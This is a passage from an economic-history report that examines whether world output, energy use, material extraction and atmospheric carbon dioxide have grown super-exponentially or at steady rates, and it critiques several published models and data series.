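Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, treats the industrial revolution as a rare event, using a model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. If an event requires k unlikely steps, each of which would usually take far longer than the time available, the probability that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to t^k. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the probability by 64, so if the event happens, it will probably happen late in the available time.

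Naudé counts at least six steps for the industrial revolution: a large population, enough knowledge, a shift towards smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture that valued useful science, and cheap energy. The list is reasonable, but the number is largely a matter of choice, since one could split institutions into property rights and finance, or merge knowledge with culture. Some items also depend on others, whereas Carter's formula needs separate steps, each with its own probability. The shift towards smaller families is particularly doubtful, since England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860.

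The data do not support the number six either. Naudé estimated k from the growth of world output between 1 and 1700 and got 0.6. He then assumed that k was 6 and calculated output for the years in between. The new series stays nearly flat for a thousand years and rises sharply after 1500, but only because the formula produces that shape, so it is not evidence for a late, sudden change. Carter's formula also describes the probability of an event, and there is no obvious reason for world output to follow the same curve before the event happens.

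Naudé separately dates the industrial revolution to about 1700, the point after which yearly output figures best fit a power law. This date roughly agrees with the English evidence, but the method can't distinguish the two views. An economy growing at a constant rate spends the same number of years in each doubling, so its yearly figures also follow a power law.

A single industrial revolution is also only weak evidence that such an event was improbable. Once British methods began to spread, no other country could industrialise independently, even if one would otherwise have done so within a century or two.

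### Evidence that could separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be reliable growth rates from the farming era. Population rose from perhaps 10 million in 5000 BCE to 450 million in 1500. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about eightfold over that time, while the step view predicts no lasting rise. Even rough data could show a difference that large, provided they were not based on historians' assumptions about steady growth. Radiocarbon counts are the obvious source, but they become scarce in the last two thousand years, when the predicted rise is greatest.

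Productivity estimates like the English ones would help settle the dispute if economists could make them for China, India and other parts of Europe, using models that allow growth to rise gradually as well as jump. Slow increases in several regions before 1600 would favour continuous acceleration, while flat productivity until new methods arrived from outside would favour a step change.

Researchers could also compare the models more fairly using existing data. They would give each model the same allowance for random shocks and errors in the estimates, then score how well it predicted each new figure from the earlier ones. Christiano's prediction about the Chinese series would be a good place to start.

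The hardest version to test is Hanson's suggestion that growth moves in steps, but a larger economy is more likely to take the next one. Any single history would then contain jumps, while the average over many possible histories would accelerate smoothly. The world has had only two such steps since foraging began, too few to show whether size made them more likely. Farming began separately in different regions, which provides a larger sample. If size mattered, regions with more foragers should have taken up farming earlier, after allowing for climate and the plants and animals available to domesticate.

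## Energy use from pre-industrial times to the present

Records of energy use over the last two centuries are better than records of output, because people weighed and taxed coal long before governments compiled national accounts. World energy use probably grew by less than 1% a year before 1850, by about 4% a year in the 1960s and by less than 2% a year in the 2010s. Its growth rate rose for a long time and then fell, peaking at about the same time as the growth rates of population and output.

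### What the series count

Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, such as in food, animal fodder, wood, coal, oil or falling water. It includes energy that people later waste, so a tonne of coal counts in full even if a power station turns only a third of its energy into electricity. Wind and water power use no fuel, so statisticians count either the electricity produced or the fuel energy a power station would have needed to produce it, which can be nearly three times as much.

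For periods without fuel statistics, historians estimate food from population, fodder from the number of working animals, and firewood from household needs. They add coal from mining and shipping records. Paolo Malanima has done this work for Europe and Paul Warde for England and Wales. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil draws on such research in *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* (2017), the source of most of the early figures below. The lowest figure comes from *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density* (Burger, Weinberger and Marquet, 2017). A gigajoule (GJ) a year is a steady flow of about 32 watts.

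| Society | GJ per person per year | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers, food only | 4 | 120 |
| Foraging societies, all energy | up to 5–7 | 160–220 |
| Egypt, New Kingdom | 10–12 | 320–380 |
| Early Roman Empire | 18 | 570 |
| Europe, 1500 | 22 | 700 |
| Europe, after 1500 and until 1800 | 17–18 | 530–570 |
| World, 2019 | 80 | 2,500 |

If average energy use per person worldwide had tripled from 6 to 18 GJ between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, total energy use would have grown only 0.01 percentage points a year faster than population, which grew about 0.04% a year. A world energy series for those millennia therefore mostly repeats the population series, including its guesses. In Malanima's figures for Europe, energy use per person falls after 1500, so total energy use there grew more slowly than population for a time.

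The growth rate of an energy series also depends on which energy sources it includes. Food and fodder made up about 45% of all energy in the early Roman Empire by Smil's estimate, about 30% in Europe in 1820, and no more than 3% in the richest societies by the 1960s. A European series that excluded them would overstate growth between 1820 and the 1960s by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

### Growth rates since 1700

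According to an often-quoted summary, world energy use rose fivefold in the nineteenth century and sixteenfold in the twentieth. These increases correspond to annual growth of 1.6% and 2.8%. Both multiples appear in The Globalist's *The History of Energy Since 10,000 B.C* (2001), a popular article.

These numbers don't fit Smil's. He estimates that wood, crop residues and dung supplied about 12 exajoules (EJ, a billion gigajoules) in 1700, and fossil fuels less than half an exajoule. By 1900 biomass and fossil fuels each supplied about 22 EJ. The total therefore rose less than fourfold in two centuries, so it could have risen fivefold in the nineteenth only if it had fallen in the eighteenth. The sixteenfold rise seems to cover fossil fuels alone, since Smil estimates that their use rose 14-fold in the twentieth century. With biomass included, the rise was about ninefold.

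| Year | Biomass (EJ) | Fossil fuels (EJ) | Total (EJ) | Growth of total per year since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 12 | under 0.5 | 12 | – |
| 1900 | 22 | 22 | 44 | 0.65% |
| 2000 | 42 | 339 | 381 | 2.2% |

The growth rate more than tripled, so the acceleration is larger in Smil's figures than in the popular ones, although both of his growth rates are lower. (His total for 2000 leaves out nuclear and hydroelectric power, which would raise the second rate slightly.)

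This is close to the two-sector example at the start of the report, in which a total accelerates because a fast-growing part overtakes a slow-growing one. Biomass grew by 0.3% a year between 1700 and 1900 and by about 0.65% after that. Coal mining grew 100-fold between 1810 and 1910, or 4.7% a year. Fossil fuels grew more slowly in the twentieth century, at about 2.7% a year, but by then they supplied most of the total. Much of the rise in the total's growth rate between the two centuries came from this shift from biomass to fossil fuels. Fitting the growth equation to the totals would give an acceleration exponent (B) of about 0.7, even though the main component's growth had slowed.

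The Globalist also estimates, very roughly, that people used two-thirds as much energy in the hundred centuries before 1900 as in the twentieth century. The earlier share is so large that growth must have been far slower for most of history. If energy use had always grown at 2.8% a year, people would have used 15 times as much energy in the twentieth century as in all earlier centuries together, instead of 1.5 times. The larger twentieth-century total is not in itself evidence of acceleration, because even under steady exponential growth, people would use more energy in each doubling time than in all the time before.

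### The peak in the 1960s

Energy use grew unusually fast in the first seven decades of the twentieth century, despite two world wars and the Depression, and its growth slowed after the oil price rise of 1973–74. Smil thinks growth would have slowed anyway, because the totals had become too large to keep growing at the old rate.

The figures from 1970 onward come from two papers by Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* (2020) and *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (2022). World energy use rose 2.8-fold between 1970 and 2019, when it reached 609 EJ. This implies about 217 EJ in 1970, nearly ten times the fossil fuel supply of 1900. Commercial energy, which leaves out most firewood and dung, therefore grew by about 3.3% a year from 1900 to 1970 and 2.1% a year from 1970 to 2019.

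| Period | Energy growth per year | Population growth per year | Growth of energy per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | about 3% | about 1.8% | about 1.1% |
| 1980–2010 | 2.0% | 1.45% | 0.5% |
| 2010–2017 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The first row is rougher than the others because it is the fifty-year change minus the changes in the later periods. *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021) gives a similar result from independent figures, in which energy use grew by 1.9% a year between 1973 and 2017.

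The slowdown came from slower growth in both population and energy use per person. In some rich countries, energy use per person had levelled off much earlier. In England and Wales it rose from 60 GJ in 1820 to 153 GJ in 1910, and a century later it was still only somewhere above 150 GJ in the richer European countries. Much of the growth since has come from other countries catching up.

Growth in electricity supply slowed from a much higher initial rate. World supply grew by about 11% a year from 1900 to 1935, by more than 9% a year until the early 1970s and by about 3.5% a year for the rest of the century. New forms of energy often grow very quickly while they are small, so a high growth rate for one of them is weak evidence of how fast total energy use is growing.

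Primary energy arguably understates the growth of technological capacity, because engines, lamps and stoves have become much more efficient. Smil estimates that people got useful heat, light or motion from at most 20% of the energy they used in 1900, more than 35% in 1950 and 50% in 2015. Useful energy therefore rose more than 30-fold in the twentieth century, or about 3.5% a year. But counting useful energy also makes the recent slowdown sharper, because rising efficiency added about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth before 1950 and only half as much afterwards. It can't add anything once efficiency approaches its physical limits.

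Narrower measures of energy use can grow faster than total energy use. *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* puts pre-industrial use of motive energy, the kind that turns wheels and pulls ploughs, at 200 kilowatt-hours a year per person, 70% of it from working animals. By 2017, the world average for motive energy and electricity was 4,400 kilowatt-hours, 22 times as much. Total energy use per person had risen perhaps four- or fivefold.

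### Energy use and population size

In DeLong and Burger (2015), in *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size*, the biologist John DeLong (not the economist Bradford De Long, who estimated world output) and the anthropologist Oskar Burger asked whether energy use had kept up with population. They described the relationship as

energy use = constant × population^ε

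where ε is the energy-population exponent. If ε is 1, energy use grows in step with population. If it is above 1, energy per person rises as population grows, and if it is below 1, energy per person falls.

They estimated ε as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of energy use and population, both for each whole series and for a moving window of 19 consecutive measurements. They shifted the window one measurement at a time and averaged the slopes over 20 consecutive windows. With yearly data, each point on the final curve draws on 38 years, so even a sudden change would look gradual.

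| Place | Years | ε, whole period | Average ε before industrialisation | Average ε after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 1.63 | – | – |
| England and Wales | 1560–2000 | 1.90 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| Sweden | 1800–2000 | 2.09 | 0.35 | 2.50 |
| United States | 1790–2012 | 1.42 | – | – |

Energy use grew roughly as fast as population in England and Wales before 1780, but more slowly than population in Sweden before 1830. The short-run exponent also varied a great deal. In England and Wales it dropped below zero at times, with low points during the Little Ice Age, the First World War and the oil crises of the 1970s. For the world as a whole, it fell from a little over 2 in the 1960s to about 1 in the 1980s, starting around the time population growth peaked.

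DeLong and Burger call an exponent above 1 a "super-exponential growth regime". They reason that if each additional person brings more than one person's share of energy, the population moves further below the limit that its resources could support. But the exponent doesn't describe growth over time. The equation implies only that

growth rate of energy use = ε × growth rate of population

so if population grows at a steady 1% a year and ε is 1.63, energy use grows at a steady 1.63%. That is ordinary exponential growth.

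Acceleration requires the further assumption that a population with more energy per person grows faster. Energy per person is proportional to population^(ε − 1). If the population growth rate were proportional to energy per person, population would grow hyperbolically with B equal to ε − 1, or 0.63. That is close to Roodman's 0.56 for population, but the added assumption has been wrong for decades. Energy per person has risen since the 1960s while the population growth rate has halved, and people in countries with the most energy tend to have the fewest children. DeLong and Burger acknowledge that this may mean resources affect population in an entirely different way.

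The exponent can rise even when growth in energy use slows. Dividing energy growth by population growth in Garrett's figures gives an exponent of about 1.4 for 1980–2010 and 1.45 for 2010–2017. Energy use grew more slowly in the second period, but population growth fell proportionally more. In a country whose population has nearly stopped growing, small changes in energy use produce very large positive or negative exponents, which probably explains part of the variability that DeLong and Burger link to wars and crises.

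The world exponent is still useful for dating the peak. Population was growing by about 2% a year in the 1960s, so an exponent slightly above 2 implies energy use was growing by more than 4% a year. In the 1980s the exponent was about 1, so energy use grew about as fast as population, at between 1.5% and 2% a year.

### A constant rate since 1850, or a hyperbola until 1950

Other researchers think the growth rate has hardly changed since the mid-nineteenth century. Jarvis, Jarvis and Hewitt, in *Resource acquisition, distribution and end-use efficiencies and the growth of industrial society* (2015), joined a historical series for 1850 to 1964 to the oil company BP's figures for 1965 to 2010. BP's figures mostly omitted firewood, so the researchers raised those figures by the average gap between the two series in the years both covered. Energy use rose about 50-fold over the 160 years, and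 the fitted growth rate was 2.4% a year, with a margin of 0.08 percentage points.

The narrow margin applies to the average growth rate, and growth in any given decade could still be far from that average. A series that averages 2.4% a year can include growth of more than 4% in the 1960s and 1.6% in the 2010s. On a logarithmic plot covering a 50-fold rise, a decade or two at either rate looks like a small bend.

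A 50-fold rise between 1850 and 2010 implies that the world used roughly 11 EJ in 1850, which is less than Smil's estimate for 1700. That is about 9 GJ a person, below his figure for ancient Egypt. Interpolating his estimates for biomass and coal instead gives about 20 EJ in 1850, and growth of only about 1.5% a year over the next half century. The case for a constant growth rate therefore depends on a low estimate of how much wood and other biomass people burned in 1850, which is the hardest part of the total to measure.

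Growth of 2.4% a year can't extend much further back. Extrapolating it to 1700 gives annual energy use of 0.3 EJ for some 600 million people, about a sixth of the energy in their food.

Jarvis and colleagues explain the constant rate by the networks of roads, pipelines and cables that carry resources. As a network expands, the average journey gets longer and a larger share of the energy goes on transport. In theory, the energy that reaches its destination in a three-dimensional network should grow as total energy to the power 3/4, so doubling the total delivers only 68% more. In data for 1971 to 2010, they found an exponent of 0.75 when they counted all transport, including people's own journeys, as a loss, and 0.84 when they used the International Energy Agency's usual definitions. Growth would slow as these losses mounted unless people kept finding better ways to extract and use energy.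 Jarvis and colleagues think people do this at just the rate needed to offset the losses.

Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the rate is 2.4% because people implicitly try to make the best use of energy over a working lifetime. Energy use growing at 2.4% a year multiplies by 2.7 in about 42 years, which is about the length of a career. But people also had working lives before 1850, when energy use grew far more slowly. Jarvis and colleagues also recognise that what looks like exponential growth could be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

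*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (Nielsen, 2018) gives a third description, based on curves fitted to 23 measures of human activity and its effects. Nielsen found that energy use followed a hyperbola until about 1950 and then fell below it, which he calls the "Great Deceleration". He found no sudden change in the measures around 1950, when many geologists and historians say they turned sharply upward in a "Great Acceleration".

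Smil's totals help show how energy use could decelerate in this sense while growing faster than ever. A hyperbola with B = 1 that passes through his figures for 1700 and 1900 reaches infinity in about 1976. To follow this curve, energy use would have had to grow by about 4% a year by 1950 and more than 6% by 1960. Actual growth of 4% or 5% was probably the fastest in history, but it was still too slow to stay on the curve.

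### Energy use and the sum of past output

Garrett and his coauthors compare the world's yearly energy use with W, the running total of inflation-adjusted world output since antiquity. In their 2022 paper, the ratio of W to yearly energy use averaged about $5.5 trillion per exajoule from 1970 to 2019, in 2019 prices, and typically differed from that average by about 4%. Over those years, energy use rose 2.8-fold and W 2.7-fold, while yearly output rose 4.5-fold.

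They compare civilisation to a growing child, who needs food mostly to stay alive and uses a small surplus to add to the body. Past production built the cities, machines and habits that now need energy every day, so energy demand depends on the whole of history and not just on this year's output. If this is right, a growth rate follows directly. Write the relationship as

E = λ × W

where E is yearly energy use and λ is a constant. Each year W increases by that year's output, Y, so E increases by λ × Y. Dividing the increase by E gives

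growth rate of energy use = Y / W

or yearly output divided by cumulative output. In 2019 output was about $84 trillion and W was $3,547 trillion, so energy use should have been growing by 2.4% a year.

Under this rule, energy growth speeds up whenever output grows faster than the running total, W. Garrett and colleagues describe such growth as super-exponential and attribute it to gains in efficiency, because producing more output from the same energy adds more to W. If output grows at a constant 3% a year, W and energy use eventually grow at 3% too, so the rule doesn't by itself make energy use infinite in a finite time.

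The rule worked well for 1980 to 2010, when it implied energy growth of 2.1% a year and the actual figure was 2.0%. For 2010 to 2017 it implied 2.4%, but actual growth slowed to 1.6%. Garrett and colleagues suggest that errors in the inflation adjustment may be responsible, and seven years is a short test. But their main evidence, the steady ratio, is not sensitive to this kind of failure, because a gap of 0.8 percentage points a year moves the ratio by only about 5% in seven years. W is also very smooth, since each year adds only about 2% to the total, and two smooth series that happen to grow at similar average rates will keep a nearly constant ratio for decades.

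Another objection is that W makes no allowance for depreciation, so a meal eaten in ancient Greece counts as much, dollar for dollar, as a power station built last year. Garrett and colleagues reply that if a fixed share of output goes into lasting growth, the lasting part stays proportional to the total. They also found that the standard economic measure of physical capital, which allows for wear and tear, rose 7.9-fold between 1970 and 2019, far more than energy use did. Critics also question their use of market exchange rates, which tend to undervalue output in poor countries. Garrett and colleagues answer that only the world total matters for their purpose.

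The largest problem with the relationship is that it gives implausible results for earlier periods. To start their running total, Garrett and colleagues assumed that the world had already produced $250 trillion worth of goods, in 2010 prices, by 1 CE. At the 2020 paper's value for λ, 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars, people in 1 CE would have used 47 EJ a year, slightly more than Smil's total for 1900. For the 170 million people they assume were alive, that is about 8,700 watts each, which is 15 times Smil's estimate for the Roman Empire and not far below use per person in the richest countries today. The ratio must have been very different in the past, so its constancy since 1970 can't reflect a general law linking energy use to cumulative production.

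The two theories also differ on the record since 1850. In an earlier paper, Garrett used output as a stand-in for energy use and concluded that energy growth had sped up considerably. Jarvis and colleagues reject this based on their own series. Smil's figures fall between the two positions, with some acceleration up to the 1960s and slower growth since.

### Physical ceilings

Exponential growth in energy use would run into physical limits within a few centuries. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which is close to the average of the past century and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. Starting from 18 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), the world would use about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. In just over 400 years, it would use more energy than the Earth receives from sunlight. It would need the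 Sun's full output after 1,300 years and the output of every star in the Milky Way after 2,400 years, even though light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

A new source of energy such as nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Murphy sets the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

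absorbed sunlight + waste heat = 4σT⁴

Here σ is a physical constant, T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates, and both terms on the left are in watts per square metre of the disc the Earth presents to the Sun. Absorbed sunlight is about 960, and waste heat was about 0.1 in 2000. Murphy then adds 33°C for the natural greenhouse effect. The table gives the warming from waste heat alone, assuming the energy doesn't come from sunlight the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

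| Years after 2000 | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | under 0.01°C |
| 100 | 140 | 0.07°C |
| 200 | 1,400 | 0.7°C |
| 300 | 14,000 | 7°C |
| 400 | 140,000 | 54°C |

The average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water about 30 years after the last row. Waste heat is a minor problem for now, with about a tenth of the effect of the energy imbalance causing climate change.

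The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko made this argument before Murphy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes him as writing in 1969 that human heat production would be comparable with the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Murphy's estimate is twice as long, mainly because growth has slowed. Budyko's estimate requires growth of about 5% a year, a reasonable reading of the trend in the 1960s. At the 1.6% growth rate of the 2010s, human heat production would take more than 550 years to match the energy from sunlight.

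Murphy offers the calculation to show that extrapolating past growth is absurd. He notes that energy growth has been slowing for 50 years, and thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades as fossil fuels run down.

Super-exponential growth would reach the same ceiling much sooner. Energy use could rise about 9,000-fold from its 2019 level, or 13 more doublings, before it matched all the sunlight reaching the Earth. It has doubled nearly four times since 1900. If it now began to follow the growth equation with B at 0.55, starting from 2% a year, it would reach infinity in 91 years and pass the sunlight limit about seven months earlier. Any hyperbolic path for energy use on Earth must therefore end within about a century, unless growth first slows further.

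Murphy also argues that the economy can't keep growing for long once energy use stops growing. Output has grown faster than energy use because the energy needed per dollar has fallen by about 1% a year, but many devices are already close to their efficiency limits. Electric motors are 80–90% efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. If half the economy depended on physical resources when their use stopped growing, and the whole economy kept growing by 2.3% a year, the physical part would shrink to 5% of the total after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and fuel would become almost free despite being scarce and essential, which Murphy considers implausible. He expects the physical share to stop shrinking at some point, and the economy to stop growing when it does.

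The last step does not follow, because energy could keep a quarter of all spending if its price rose relative to other prices, and inflation-adjusted output would still grow as long as the other three-quarters of the economy kept improving. Physics limits how much energy those improvements can use, but that doesn't mean medicine, software or entertainment must stop getting better when the energy supply is fixed.

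## Materials, carbon emissions and other resource use

The weight of materials extracted worldwide grew by 1.2% a year from 1900 to 1945 and by 3.7% a year from 1945 to 1973. In this series, the "Great Acceleration" after about 1950 was therefore a real rise in the growth rate. The rate halved after 1973, rose again in the 2000s during China's building boom, and has fallen since.

Growth rates are needed because the best-known charts of the Great Acceleration use linear vertical axes, on which even growth at a constant percentage rate eventually looks like a sudden upturn.

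### How researchers count materials

Material flow accounting adds up the weight of everything people take from nature in a year, apart from water and air. It divides these materials into four categories. Biomass includes crops, wood, fish and the grass that livestock graze. Fossil fuels are mainly coal, oil and gas. Metal ores include the waste rock that smelters never use, and non-metallic minerals are mostly sand, gravel and clay for building.

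Krausmann, Lauk and colleagues (2018), in *From resource extraction to outflows of wastes and emissions*, compiled a global time series of about 150 materials from 1900 to 2015. Because grazed grass isn't weighed, they estimated it from how much livestock need to eat. They also estimated the gravel under roads and buildings, which most earlier accounts had left out. This gravel made up 7% of the total in 2015.

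They thought their figure for total extraction could be wrong by 23% either way in 1900 and by 16% in 2015. Even if the errors for the two years ran in opposite directions, extraction would have grown by 1.8% to 2.5% a year over the period. Data for individual countries are patchier. Plank, Streeck and colleagues (2022), in *Compilation of an economy-wide material flow database for 14 stock-building materials*, noted that international data sets still lacked century-long coverage of the most important materials and countries.

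### Growth rates since 1900

World extraction rose 12-fold between 1900 and 2015, to 89 billion tonnes a year. The table gives Krausmann's growth rates in percent a year.

| Period | Biomass | Fossil fuels | Metal ores | Other minerals | Total | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1945–1973 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1973–2002 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
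| 2002–2015 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Use of all four groups of materials grew faster after 1945, so a shift from slow-growing biomass to fast-growing minerals doesn't fully explain the acceleration. Faster population growth accounts for about a third of the increase in the growth rate of total use, and faster growth in use per person accounts for the rest.

Nielsen found no sudden change around 1950 in the measures he studied, but material extraction shows one. A hyperbola with an acceleration exponent (B) of 1, drawn through the totals for 1900 and 1945, reaches three times the 1900 level by 1973, while actual extraction reached nearly five times the 1900 level. The comparison exaggerates the break somewhat, because two world wars and the Depression held down extraction before 1945 and some of the later growth was recovery.

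Over longer periods the acceleration disappears. Extraction grew by an average of 2.2% a year from 1900 to 1973 and 2.3% a year from 1973 to 2015, which is close to exponential growth with large swings. It multiplied by 2.6 between 1973 and 2015, so its growth rate would have risen by about two-thirds if it had followed the growth equation with B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output. Instead, growth was slightly slower after 2002 than in the postwar boom.

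The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) International Resource Panel maintains a database of more recent figures, starting in 1970. UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* reported that material extraction rose from 30.9 billion tonnes in 1970 to 95.1 billion in 2020, and projected that it would reach 106.6 billion in 2024.

| Period | Growth of world extraction per year |
|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | 2.1% |
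| 2000–2012 | 3.5% |
| 2012–2020 | 1.0% |
| 2020–2024 | 2.9% |

The last row starts in a pandemic year and relies partly on modelling, so it is weak evidence of a new acceleration. Growth averaged about 1.6% a year from 2012 to 2024, a little below Krausmann's figure for 1973–2002. *Global material flows and resource productivity* (Schandl, Marcos‐Martinez and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same database, dates the slowdown to about 2014.

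Krausmann told Knowable Magazine that industrialisation in Europe and North America drove the surge in iron ore extraction and carbon emissions after the Second World War, and that emerging economies such as China drove the next surge, around 2000. China accounted for 61% of the gross increase in material use between 2002 and 2010. If its use had stayed level over those years, the world total would have grown by about 1% a year instead of about 3.5%. An acceleration that depends so heavily on urban construction in one country can end when that construction slows, even if technology keeps improving everywhere.

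The weight of things in use is arguably a better measure of capacity than yearly extraction, since a bridge keeps working long after its gravel was quarried. Krausmann and colleagues estimate that the world's buildings, roads, machines and other durable goods weighed 961 billion tonnes in 2015, 27 times as much as in 1900. Dividing each year's net addition by the existing stock gives growth of about 1.4% in 1900 and 3.2% in both 2002 and 2015. UNEP estimates a net addition of 31 billion tonnes in 2019, the same as Krausmann's figure for 2015, but the stock was larger by then, so growth was about 2.9%. The growth rate of the stock therefore rose during the twentieth century but not after 2002.

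### Human pressure on the environment since the year 1

For earlier centuries, researchers have to rely on models. Marina Fischer-Kowalski, Fridolin Krausmann and Irene Pallua (2014), in *A Sociometabolic Reading of the Anthropocene*, used the equation

pressure = population × energy use per person × technology

where technology means the effect of each unit of energy on the carbon cycle. They estimated these factors separately for foraging, farming and industrial societies and added up the results.

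In one model, human pressure on the environment rose about fivefold between the years 1 and 1500, with population and energy use per person contributing about equally. After 1500, higher energy use per person roughly tripled the effect of population growth. Technology multiplied that effect by another 1.5 because people switched from biomass to fossil fuels.

A fivefold rise over 1,500 years averages about 0.11% a year. Population grew about 16-fold between 1500 and 2010, so the later factors imply a 70-fold rise, or about 0.8% a year. Growth was faster after 1500, but two averages can't show whether it accelerated steadily or jumped.

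The earlier average is also uncertain. If population and energy use per person contributed equally to a fivefold rise, each must have more than doubled. Smil's estimates of energy use per person in the Roman Empire and in Europe in 1500 differ by only about a fifth, so most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, or from farmers replacing foragers. Fischer-Kowalski and her coauthors call their calculation a "toy" model, and that description seems accurate.

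### Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere

Carbon dioxide has a much better long record than materials do, because bubbles in polar ice preserve old air. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, used ice cores for 1850–1954 and direct measurements for 1959–2009 to compare two curves:

exponential: level = c + a × e^(rt)

hyperbolic: level = c + a × (T − t)^(−1/δ)

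Here c is a baseline, a sets the scale, r is the growth rate of the part above the baseline, T is the date of the singularity, and δ controls how sharply the curve bends.

The exponential and hyperbolic curves fitted about equally well within each period. But the exponential growth rate rose from 0.66% a year in the earlier period to 1.6% in the later one, and the hyperbolic curve, which has a singularity in 2129, fitted better over the whole 160 years. Hüsler and Sornette concluded that carbon dioxide was probably growing super-exponentially and showed no sign of slowing.

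This evidence was weaker than they suggested. The hyperbolic curve reduced the squared errors by only 12%, even though it has one more adjustable constant. The exponential fitted to all the data also grows by 2.4% a year, faster than the exponentials fitted to each period separately. This happens because each fit has its own baseline, so the growth rates are not comparable.

By 2014, with more data, they had changed their conclusion. They found that carbon dioxide had grown super-exponentially until 1990 and that its growth had then gradually slowed, averaging about 2% a year in the most recent decade. For population, they put the end of super-exponential growth in the mid-1960s. They thought the population growth rate had levelled off at about 1% a year, but it has kept falling since.

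Carbon dioxide may have kept accelerating until 1990, even though growth in energy use peaked in the 1960s, because it stays in the air for centuries. Its level above the pre-industrial baseline therefore behaves like a running total of past emissions. As with Garrett's running total of output, its growth rate rises as long as the yearly additions grow faster than the total, even if growth in those additions is slowing.

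*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* found that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000, by about 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. This relationship broke down after 2000, as population growth slowed while carbon dioxide kept climbing. The paper predicts that yearly additions to the atmosphere will peak in 2030 and halve by 2070.

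That date is an assumption, because the paper fixed the turning point of its carbon dioxide curve at the population singularity. The paper also predicted that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the actual population had already passed that level by 2026. The fitted curve is more useful for describing the past than for forecasting. On that curve, the growth rate of carbon dioxide above the baseline peaks at about 1.8% around 2012, although the yearly additions keep getting larger. A higher baseline would move the peak a few years earlier.

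*Dynamics of global atmospheric CO2 concentration* (2014) describes emissions since the industrial revolution as almost exponential, but their growth has since slowed. UNEP's totals and shares imply that the weight of fossil fuels extracted grew by about 4% a year in the 2000s and only about 0.5% a year in the 2010s. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists who track emissions, likewise found that fossil fuel emissions grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s and less than 1% a year in the decade to 2024. Emissions still reached a record high in 2024.

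### Whether output has separated from material use

Economists call it relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when resource use falls while output grows. The world has seen relative decoupling for most of the past century. In Krausmann's figures, materials used per unit of output fell by 0.9% a year from 1900 to 1945, 0.5% from 1945 to 1973, 1.3% from 1973 to 2002 and 0.5% from 2002 to 2015.

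The result for the last period depends on how economists compare output between countries. Krausmann's main series adjusts for differences in local prices. With output converted at market exchange rates, which give poorer countries less weight, materials per unit of output rose by 0.4% a year after 2002.

UNEP's figures show a modest improvement in material efficiency since 1970, although UNEP describes it as stagnant and says material use has grown in line with output. Output grew about 5.2-fold between 1970 and 2024 and extraction 3.4-fold, so each tonne supported about 50% more output in 2024, a gain of roughly 0.75% a year. The International Resource Panel reports much faster gains in output per worker and per unit of energy.

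Between 2002 and 2010, domestic material use fell by a combined 2.4 billion tonnes in 62 countries, mostly in the United States, Japan and Italy, and rose by 21 billion tonnes in 165 others. These national figures understate the material use of countries that import finished goods, because the ore and coal used to make a car are counted in the country where the factory is. Material footprints correct for this by assigning materials to the country of the product's final buyer. World totals don't have this problem, and they show no sustained fall.

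The main projections also do not imply a return to super-exponential growth. Krausmann and colleagues calculated that extraction would reach 218 billion tonnes in 2050 if every country built up as much per person as industrialised countries have now and efficiency kept improving at its past rate. Extraction would have to grow about 2.6% a year to reach that level, more slowly than it did in 2002–15. UNEP projects that, without new policies, extraction will rise 60% between 2020 and 2060, which is only 1.2% a year.

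### Why resource use is a poor measure of capacity

Material use can fall because people have become more capable. For example, an engineer who designs an equally strong bridge with half the steel has improved technology while reducing material use. Material use fell in the United States and Japan between 2002 and 2010, so treating it as a measure of technological capacity would imply that both countries became less capable.

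Material extraction can rise without any improvement in technology. As miners exhaust the richest deposits, they have to dig up more rock for each tonne of copper, and the extra rock counts as growth. Weight is also a crude measure of technological capacity. Sand, gravel and similar minerals made up 48% of extraction in 2020, so a boom in road building affects the total far more than a major advance in electronics.

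Greater efficiency doesn't always reduce resource use, because it makes a service cheaper and people may then use more of it. Suppose new engines need half as much fuel for the same work. If the lower cost leads people to use 40% more engine power, fuel use falls by 30%. If it leads them to triple their use of engine power, fuel use rises by 50%. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal and steam engines in 1865, and economists now call the extra demand a rebound effect.

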